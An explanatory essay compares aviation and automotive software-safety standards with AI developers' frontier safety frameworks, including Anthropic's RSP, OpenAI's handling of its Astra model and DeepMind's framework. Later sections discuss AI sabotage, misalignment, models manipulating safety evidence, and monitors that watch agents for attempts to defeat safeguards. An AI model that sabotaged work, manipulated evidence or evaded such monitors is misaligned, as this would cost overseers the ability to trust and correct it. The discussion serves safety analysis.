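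Independence is also hard to assess separately. Engineers who are approved by the FAA but employed by manufacturers do much of the agency's software oversight. Critics could call this a conflict of interest. Defenders say that these engineers know the system better than an outsider could, and that the arrangement lets far more people take part in checking. A study comparing companies that used DO-178B with companies that didn't would measure the combined effect of all these differences and the objectives.

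Several participants in the 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. If they are right, the standards may still be useful, especially for weaker teams. But another industry that adopted the same objectives could get worse results if it lacked the experience and habits of aircraft companies.

Changes within aviation could help to separate these effects. Rushby reported in 2011 that companies were outsourcing much of their software work to places without a tradition of safety culture, while Boeing and Airbus supervised their subcontractors less closely than before. These changes should make dangerous faults more common if safety depends mainly on culture and supervision, but should make little difference if it depends mainly on the objectives. But companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders usually learn about such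 faults only after an incident.

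## 2017 to 2026: machine learning and general-purpose models

DO-178C and ISO 26262 both assume that people decide what software should do, write it down, and then write code that does it. In machine learning, engineers instead choose a model's structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

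Standards bodies have begun to address learned components that perform one defined task, such as detecting pedestrians. General-purpose models are harder for standards to cover because they have no defined task.

### What learned components break

Under DO-178C, a reviewer can follow a system requirement down to the code that implements it. For a camera system that detects pedestrians, the top-level requirement is easy to write. The layer below would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how to do that, so engineers train a model on labelled pictures instead. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) calls this missing specification the "semantic gap". Training doesn't close this gap, because engineers can't isolate the part of the model that recognises pedestrians.

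Test coverage also loses most of its meaning, as the earlier ground-spoiler example can show. That program extended the spoilers if the left wheels (A) or the right wheels (B) were on the ground and the engines were at idle (C). A single artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, can learn the same rule. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it extends the spoilers if

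1 × A + 1 × B + 2 × C > 2.5.

One set of wheels down with the engines at idle gives 3, so the spoilers extend. Idle engines alone give 2, as do both sets of wheels down without idle engines, so in either case the spoilers stay retracted.

Suppose training gives B a weight of 0.4 instead of 1. If only the right wheels are down and the engines are at idle, the sum is 2.4 and the spoilers wrongly stay in. Only a stored number has changed, not the code. The code contains one decision with one condition, so two tests are enough for full MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion in DO-178C. A tester could choose the left wheels down with idle engines, then all wheels up with the engines above idle, and the faulty neuron would pass both tests. In the original program, MC/DC would have required a test of the right wheels.

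Eight tests would cover every combination of these three inputs, but a camera image has millions of pixel values. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) states that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, describes code coverage as inapplicable to AI.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom note that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80% to 99%, far short of what safety integrity levels require. A detector that is right 99% of the time and checks ten images a second makes 360 mistakes an hour. SIL 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The comparison is rough, because one mistake may do no harm if the detector gets the next image right. But an obstacle it misses once will look much the same a tenth of a second later, so engineers can't treat successive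 mistakes as independent. Railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, for example to predict when track equipment will need maintenance.

Mathematics can provide some limited guarantees. Suppose that a model gives each image x a score f(x) and reports an obstacle if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can build the model so that a small change in the image can only cause a small change in the score:

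|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K × ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the size of the change and K is a known constant. If the score is above the threshold by a margin m, no change smaller than m/K can reverse the answer. With a margin of 0.6 and K = 2, the answer is safe against any change smaller than 0.3. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest that when this radius is too small, the system should fall back on a slower method or a human. The guarantee only shows that the answer is stable around one image, though, not that it is correct. A model could be very stable in its belief that an overturned lorry is open sky.

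A learned detector can also cause a crash when every component works and the code has no errors, for example because its training images included too few people in wheelchairs. Checking for broken parts or departures from the specification would not reveal the problem, because no specification described what a person in a wheelchair looks like.

### New standards for cars

ISO 21448, which carmakers use alongside ISO 26262, covers harm of this kind. Under the standard, engineers treat the detector's weakness as a functional insufficiency and look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose it. Low sun behind a pedestrian might be one. When engineers find a triggering condition, they change the design or restrict where the system may operate, then test again. Locherer and colleagues accept that engineers will not find every triggering condition before release. The standard also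 doesn't cover the whole life of a learned model. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) notes that ISO 21448 has no framework for assuring the quality of training data.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) fills part of this gap. It leaves the hazard analysis to the existing standards, so engineers determine a function's ASIL in the usual way. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of the AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies. It also adds a life cycle for datasets, a method for deriving safety requirements for the model, and measures for monitoring the model on the road.

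But the ISO document does not specify how much of this work is enough. Its introduction states that detailed requirements are "not possible" because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly. Each project must instead produce its own assurance argument, or safety case. For ordinary code, a team working at ASIL D can look up in ISO 26262 that branch coverage is highly recommended. For a learned detector, the team must argue that its training images and tests are sufficient, and an assessor must judge the argument.

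Locherer and colleagues report that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, and TR 5469 also require an assurance argument. They add that the argument needs checking after release, because some risks will remain and the surroundings may change. Their example is a counter that raises an alarm when a person detector misses someone in five consecutive images. The alarm would show that a claim in the safety case had failed, ideally before anyone was hurt. The counter requires another source of information about who was there, such as a second sensor or a later review of recordings.

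Few companies seem to have adopted ISO/PAS 8800 formally. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve industry professionals and researchers for their master's thesis. Some knew the document well, but company-wide procedures for following it were largely absent. A small group of volunteers can't show how common this is across the industry. According to the thesis, leaving the work until late can cause long delays, because a team that fails a requirement on its data may have to collect new data, retrain the model and verify it again, which takes much longer than rewriting some code.

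### Levels for AI components

None of these documents gives AI its own equivalent of a SIL or an ASIL, with methods specified for each level. The closest equivalent is a pair of classifications in TR 5469, the usage level and the technology class. The usage level describes the task the AI performs in the system. The technology class describes how complex the problem is and how far existing standards can show that the technology is safe enough. In Class I, existing standards are sufficient, and ISO gives ISO 26262 as an example. An engineer could combine a function's existing SIL or ASIL with these two classifications to decide how much extra evidence to collect. However, ISO/PAS 8800 does not include the classifications in its requirements, and the technology class measures how well current methods fit a model, not how much harm the model could do.

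A simpler policy is to keep AI out of the more critical levels. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read two tables in IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, because it can make software less predictable and harder to understand and verify. They thought this effectively banned AI from much of critical infrastructure, and regretted it because AI might save energy there.

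### Aviation stops at level C

SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the draft. Engineers still start with a functional hazard assessment, but they cannot use the standard if the result is software level A or B. A learned component is therefore eligible only if its failure would be major at worst.

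Within that limit, the draft sets objectives for data, training and testing that grow with the severity of a failure. It treats the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit. Training must be supervised, meaning the model learns from labelled examples, and must finish before the system enters service. The finished model then either meets its requirements or doesn't. A later edition is to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers commonly use that method for large language models, so the first edition would exclude most of those as well.

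The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. Members submitted about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a report on reinforcement learning as due in mid-2027.

The European regulator, EASA, is writing rules in parallel. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much the human user still does:

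| EASA level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides |
| 2 | Works with a person, and may act on its own under human oversight |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention |

These levels measure the AI's authority, and criticality is a separate criterion. A level 1 assistant could still contribute to a catastrophe if it misled a pilot during landing. EASA wants the amount of assurance to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool whose output someone else fully checks may not need qualification of its own.

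EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it is "initially limiting the criticality level" of AI systems and ruling out learning during operation. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system will work, show that the data represent those conditions, and keep the test data independent of the training data. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not published its responses by September and that a second proposal was to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 before 2035.

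Both industries have reason to be cautious, because level A requires more confidence than level C and engineers don't yet know how to produce that extra confidence for a learned model. The authorities have therefore capped the criticality at which machine learning can be used, instead of writing level A objectives for it that nobody could justify.

### The eight steps, applied to a general-purpose model

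To cap a system's criticality, somebody has to know what the system is for. Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps of safety engineering show how much else depends on that knowledge. The table compares an aircraft autopilot with a general-purpose model.

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors, trained crew | Any user and any connected system |
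| 2. State what the system must do | Hold a set altitude | No fixed task |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose drops without a command | Most hazards depend on a use that nobody has chosen yet |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | No definite list of hazards to guard against |
| 5. Validate those requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard | Nothing complete to check them against |
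| 6. Specify how the system works | Control laws, sensors, backups | Training produces the workings |
| 7. Verify the implementation | Code review, static analysis, tests | Tests from the outside |
| 8. Make the safety case | An argument built on steps 1 to 7 | Every gap above carries over |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system built on machine learning, because engineers don't know in detail how it works. They say steps 1 to 5 are hard for general-purpose models in particular, because people use them as components in so many different applications.

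Suppose a model sometimes changes a digit when it copies a number. This is harmless in a birthday poem, but the same error could lead to a tenfold overdose in a hospital's summary of a patient's notes, or open a valve too far in a chemical plant. The hazard depends on where the model is used, so a developer who knows only the model can't rate it.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building the applications must carry out the first five steps. The hospital's software supplier knows who reads the summaries and what happens if they are wrong, but it usually doesn't know how the model was built or how it will behave after the next update. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest asking which general claims about a model would most help those companies. For example, a model developer might state an error rate for copying numbers and give evidence for it.

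### Why more testing is not enough

Developers mostly rely on random testing and on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods provide very low confidence. Their point that critical systems need different methods, not just more effort, also applies here.

Part of the reason is statistical. To be 95% confident that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one request in a million, testers need about 3 million requests without a dangerous answer. That is feasible because a model answers in seconds. But the result holds only if the test includes each kind of request in the same proportion as real use, and testers don't know those proportions for uses that don't exist yet. Even if the claim were true, a model at that limit handling 100 million requests a day would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. Bloomfield and Rushby warn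 that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

They also describe a missing link between test results and safety claims. MC/DC measurements describe tests, but engineers have a theory of how such testing works that lets them infer something useful from the results, such as the absence of unreachable code. Red-teaming has no comparable theory. If ten testers find no dangerous answer in a month, nobody can calculate what this implies about next year's users. Using a hundred testers would be worthwhile because they would probably find more problems, but it would not supply the theory.

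They recommend building a system around the model with a guard, a separate and simpler component that checks the model's output or its effects and blocks anything unsafe. Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A nuclear reactor is very complicated, but a protection system can keep it safe by monitoring a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and flow, and shutting it down if any of them leaves its safe range. Similarly, a guard at the chemical plant could block any command that would take the pressure above a limit, regardless of any reasons in the model's output. Engineers could develop the guard to a high integrity level with conventional methods, and would then need less confidence in the model.

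Someone must still know what the safe range is. Engineers can work this out for the chemical plant. For a chatbot that discusses medicine, chemistry and law with the public, no small set of measurements separates safe answers from dangerous ones. A second learned model can classify the answers, but engineers must then assure that model too, with the same weak methods. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government safety frameworks they examined mostly proposed to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They found no mention of guards, hazard analysis or validated requirements in those frameworks.

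They also ask developers to work through all eight steps for a set of representative applications, which could include the hospital summary. A full hazard analysis for ten such uses would not cover the thousands of others, but it would show where a proposed method fails and produce worked examples for companies with similar uses. Choosing the set is hard. Nuclear engineers define worst credible events, such as the largest plausible tsunami, and design for those, but Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it may be difficult to list enough such events for AI.

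### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI's behaviour satisfies the specification, as far as the world model is accurate. The British research agency ARIA funds related work in its Safeguarded AI programme.

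Bloomfield and Rushby exempt this from their criticism of weak methods, but find that it covers only three of their steps: the environment (1), the safety requirements (4) and verification (7). They acknowledge that the other steps may be implicit. These include hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case, which they consider the most important and the most likely to go wrong.

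The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the objection. MCAS met its requirements, so it would have passed a verifier that checked the software against them. The verifier could have caught the problem only if the world model had included a sensor stuck at the wrong angle and pilots who took longer than three seconds to respond, and the specification had ruled out the resulting dive. Boeing's engineers had missed that scenario. A proof can greatly increase confidence in step 7, where aviation already does well. The world model for a general-purpose AI model might have to describe a large part of society.

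### Defining the use first

Khlaaf would start with how a model is used. In a paper published by the security firm Trail of Bits, she calls the risk of general models "intractable" as long as nobody defines the conditions in which they operate. She borrows a solution from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions a system is designed for, such as motorways in clear weather. A car that is safe within that domain may be unsafe on a city street in snow, and its developers don't claim that it is safe there.

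For AI in general, Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings:

- the application, such as medicine or law
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the model learned from
- the route by which harm could occur, for example the training data or the user interface
- characteristics such as age, disability or race that could expose some groups to more harm
- the assets at stake, including money and equipment

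A team goes through the headings for one application and asks which hazards could arise from each heading or combination of headings. It then rates every hazard by severity and likelihood, using a scheme adapted from the US Department of Defense's. A model with several uses needs a separate assessment for each use.

She compares this to aviation, where authorities approve a particular design under particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She thinks that insisting on first working out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task would be unproductive and contrary to established safety practice.

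Khlaaf also objects to treating alignment, the effort to make AI pursue human values and goals, as safety. A system requirement describes what the developers want the system to do, whereas safety concerns the harm it could do, including when it does what they wanted. For example, an automated car may have a requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. It also needs a separate safety requirement not to force other drivers to brake hard while doing so.

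Khlaaf's method would bring a hospital's summary tool much closer to the existing standards by giving it a defined use, a list of hazards and a level of criticality. But the team still couldn't estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which she describes as an open problem. A scheme that grades by severity alone, like DO-178C, would avoid this problem, but it would not establish what work is sufficient at each level.

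The other difficulty is keeping the model within its operational design domain. A hospital can restrict what its own tool does, but the company that trained the model may also sell it to thousands of other customers and offer it directly to the public. A domain that covered all these uses would be too broad to analyse, and a narrow one would not describe how people use the model.

### Misuse and later discoveries

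Some users will deliberately use a model outside its intended domain. Airlines select and train their pilots, and the hazard analysis can assume that pilots want to land safely, but the public includes people who want to cause harm. Engineers usually separate safety, which concerns a system's effect on its surroundings, from security, which concerns attacks on the system. Misuse of an AI model involves both, because a criminal who gets a model to help with fraud attacks its safeguards and harms a third party. Khlaaf recommends treating such threats as one kind of hazard within a safety assessment and using security methods to investigate them.

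Deliberate misuse also changes the meaning of a failure rate. Suppose that a safeguard fails on one in 1,000 attempts. If an accident needs one chance event, a rate of 1/1,000 is the relevant number. An attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A skilled attacker learns from each failure and will probably need fewer attempts. Once a method works, others can copy it. The nuclear industry addresses this with the design basis threat, a defined attacker with stated resources whom the plant must be able to withstand. Engineers can test against this threat, but someone has to decide how capable the attacker is, and that choice may largely determine how well the system is protected.

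People may also discover abilities that a model's developer never tested. An autopilot does not acquire new functions after certification, but users of a released general-purpose model can connect it to other software, train it further, or find a better way to instruct it. Any of these could create a hazard missing from the original analysis. Freezing the weights, as the aviation draft requires, would not prevent this, because the software and instructions around the model can still change.

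An aircraft company that moves approved software to another aircraft has to reassess the hazards there. Bloomfield and Rushby want similar reassessment for AI, using safety cases that developers update frequently and can partly automate. This would work for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can restrict or withdraw. A developer that has published a model's weights can still revise the safety case, but it can't recall the copies.

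### Worst-case capabilities as a substitute

Defenders of the current approach can reply that a developer does not need to know every use of a model. It can identify the worst thing anyone could do with the model, test whether the model is capable of it, and set the level of assurance accordingly. The commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit follow this reasoning, as do the levels several developers have written for themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach plausible when the eventual applications are unknown.

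This approach has respectable precedents, since DO-178C grades software by the worst effect alone and nuclear engineers design for the worst credible events. It also deals directly with misuse, which a description of the intended use tends to leave out. A negative result would be useful too, because if nobody could get meaningful help with a biological weapon from a model, that hazard would be absent from every application built on it, and no customer would have to analyse it again.

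Tests can show what a model can do much more easily than what it can't. A successful test proves that the model has a capability, but when a test doesn't find one, a better method might still succeed, and users have years to look for it. Developers would therefore need a safety margin between the capabilities they measure and those they assume, and there is no theory for deciding how wide to make it.

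Capability is also a poor guide to many ordinary hazards. The model that changes digits in patients' notes is dangerous because it is not capable enough. A small, cheap model would get the lowest rating on a scale of dangerous capabilities, though in a hospital it might do more harm than a stronger one. DO-178C avoids this mistake because it rates software by the worst effect a failure could have in a known aircraft, while a capability test leaves out where the model will be used.

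Bloomfield and Rushby also object that the Seoul commitments don't explain how the particular applications, hazards and environments were chosen. Other studies of healthcare, law and education had found very different hazards, such as unfairness and economic harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that commitments cover representative risks as well as the worst ones.

The two approaches serve different needs and could work together. Worst-case capabilities can justify a minimum level of assurance for the model itself, wherever people use it, since only its developer can do that work before release. They cannot justify a maximum, because a company that puts the model into a hospital or a chemical plant would still need its own hazard analysis, which might show that its use requires more confidence than the developer's evidence can provide.

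## 2023 to 2026: safety levels written by AI developers

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that graded AI models by how dangerous they could be and matched safeguards to each grade. Anthropic called the grades AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them on biosafety levels, which determine how strictly laboratories must contain different germs. A laboratory usually knows which germ it is handling, whereas an AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and may learn more after release.

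The policy was the first frontier safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024.

### The three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

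- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.
- An organisation relies heavily on an AI system that could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

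For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. For the first threshold, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, and measures against theft of the model's weights. For the fourth threshold, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, but does not promise to reach that level.

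ASLs now have a smaller role. Anthropic still uses the term for safeguards it already has in place. For future models, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains its two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards before release. If a model could create new routes to severe harm, its capability is Critical and it needs safeguards during development too. The company's leadership makes decisions under the framework, with advice from an internal group.

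Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. In April 2026 the company introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

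### What Anthropic and OpenAI loosened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Its reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now commits to delays in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close.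 The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, in which case it must match their precautions before going ahead. Most of the time, neither condition is likely to hold.

GovAI's analysis concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also implies that the old commitment might have failed when it was needed.

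Anthropic has also relaxed several smaller requirements, most of them before the rewrite, and it records each change with a reason:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing |
| October 2024 | Dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between tested models and the threshold | Nobody could predict the margin with confidence |
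| March 2025 | Stopped promising to define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main route to harm |
| July 2026 | Limited the full text of its risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company |

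Most of these reasons are plausible individually. The sixfold margin, for example, was meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous, and as with capability tests generally, no theory existed for setting its width. But Anthropic had also broken some of the rules it relaxed. In its review of the first year, on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

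Some of the changes strengthened oversight. The 2026 rewrite added public risk reports every three to six months. A later revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

OpenAI made its largest cut to the framework in April 2025, when it removed persuasion. It now handles that risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A car company that found a hazard hard to rate could not remove it from its ISO 26262 analysis in this way.

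### Astra, from threshold to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, for its ability to attack computer systems. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's internal evaluations in early August 2026 showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, after experts had also assessed the model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on a possibility was cautious, and resembles the advice to car engineers to choose the worse of two controllability classes when they are unsure which applies.

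OpenAI then moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools and paused any activity that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

By OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident that involved its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Astra had no part in the incident.)

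In the new monitoring system, detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model generates. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

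On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable it had broadly deployed. The company said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

The process took four weeks from first suspicion to broad release. OpenAI acted quickly and accepted real costs and delays, but it designed much of the response after the model had reached the threshold. After the 2025 revision, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI was still defining the security requirements as it applied them, and it promised to revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together. By contrast, an engineer working on an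 ASIL D function under ISO 26262 can look up the required methods before work starts.

OpenAI (2026) kept updating the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, after the release. It added results from updated alignment evaluations on 22 September and, a week later, an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that runs all the time may create hazards that a chatbot does not, so it needs a new assessment, just as approved software does when it is installed in a new aircraft.

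### Compared with ASIL and software levels

| | Aircraft and car standards | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | The harm from a failure in a known product | Mostly what the model can do | What the model can do |
| What the level requires | Listed objectives or methods | The company's planned safeguards, and an argument about the remaining risk | Safeguards that the company considers sufficient |
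| Who checks | Colleagues or assessors and, for aircraft, the authority | Internal experts, with outside reviewers for some reports | An internal advisory group |
| Who decides on release | The authority for aircraft, the manufacturer for most American cars | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership |
| What happens if work falls short | The authority can refuse approval, or seek a recall of a defective car | The company reports the shortfall, and delays the model if it sees fit | The company pauses or restricts the work |

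Anthropic's third threshold comes closest to the older standards because it depends on how much an organisation relies on the AI and what the AI can access. The same model could be below the threshold as a writing assistant and above it when it helps to train its own successor. The other thresholds don't depend on where people use the model.

A software level mainly determines how much checking a program needs, so moving from level C to level B requires more checking even if the code doesn't change. By contrast, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it mainly changed the protections around the model. The 2025 forum post also criticised the framework for not specifying how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. Two developers could install the same classifier, one after a week of attempts to defeat it and the other after a year, and both could say they had met the requirement.

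The test that assigns the level has a similar problem. Testers can easily underrate a model without good capability elicitation, which means using prompts and tools to bring out the model's full abilities. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, compared 12 companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 dealt with accountability and future updates, but only seven covered elicitation and only eight gave conditions for halting development. In its first-year review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of badly underrating its models was low.

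Anthropic has started to ask for stronger evidence as risk increases. While the risk of sabotage is only plausible, Anthropic says the argument against sabotage can be fairly simple and can rely on what the model is unable to do. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", including an analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Nobody has defined how much evidence meets either standard, and ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how much is enough for learned components in cars either.

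Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, it thinks its other protections would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Much therefore depends on how sure the company can be of the first judgement. A reader cannot tell whether "very unlikely" means one chance in 50 or one in 5,000. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to put numbers on such claims.

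### Eleven months without a safeguard

The same risk report disclosed a serious failure of the ASL-3 safeguards. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web, 2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

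A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

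Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model, which leaves 62. That number is small, but it depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests to another Claude model.

Aircraft engineers would call this a hidden failure, which the FAA expects designers to eliminate or keep brief. One setting disabled both the safeguard and the record that could have revealed the problem. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no comparable limit on how long a safeguard can be down. It does require the company to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, so the public learned of the gap from Anthropic. Anthropic also decided what to do next, whereas a carmaker with a defective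 safety system can face a recall.

### Grading one's own product

A developer that writes its own framework chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and earns money from the release. Anthropic concedes that work on safeguards "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It also notes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

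Of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated AI research was the hardest to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force, but warned that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. In the accompanying risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

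Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The threshold can now be met in two ways. One is for AI to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI progress to double its pace, plausibly because of automation. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, as measured by computing power and the efficiency of algorithms together, doubling the pace would mean two years of progress in one, or a factor of

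9 × 9 = 81.

The July revision also addressed the case where AI does much of the research but progress stays at its usual pace because other sources of improvement are drying up. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The reasoning makes sense, but it means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

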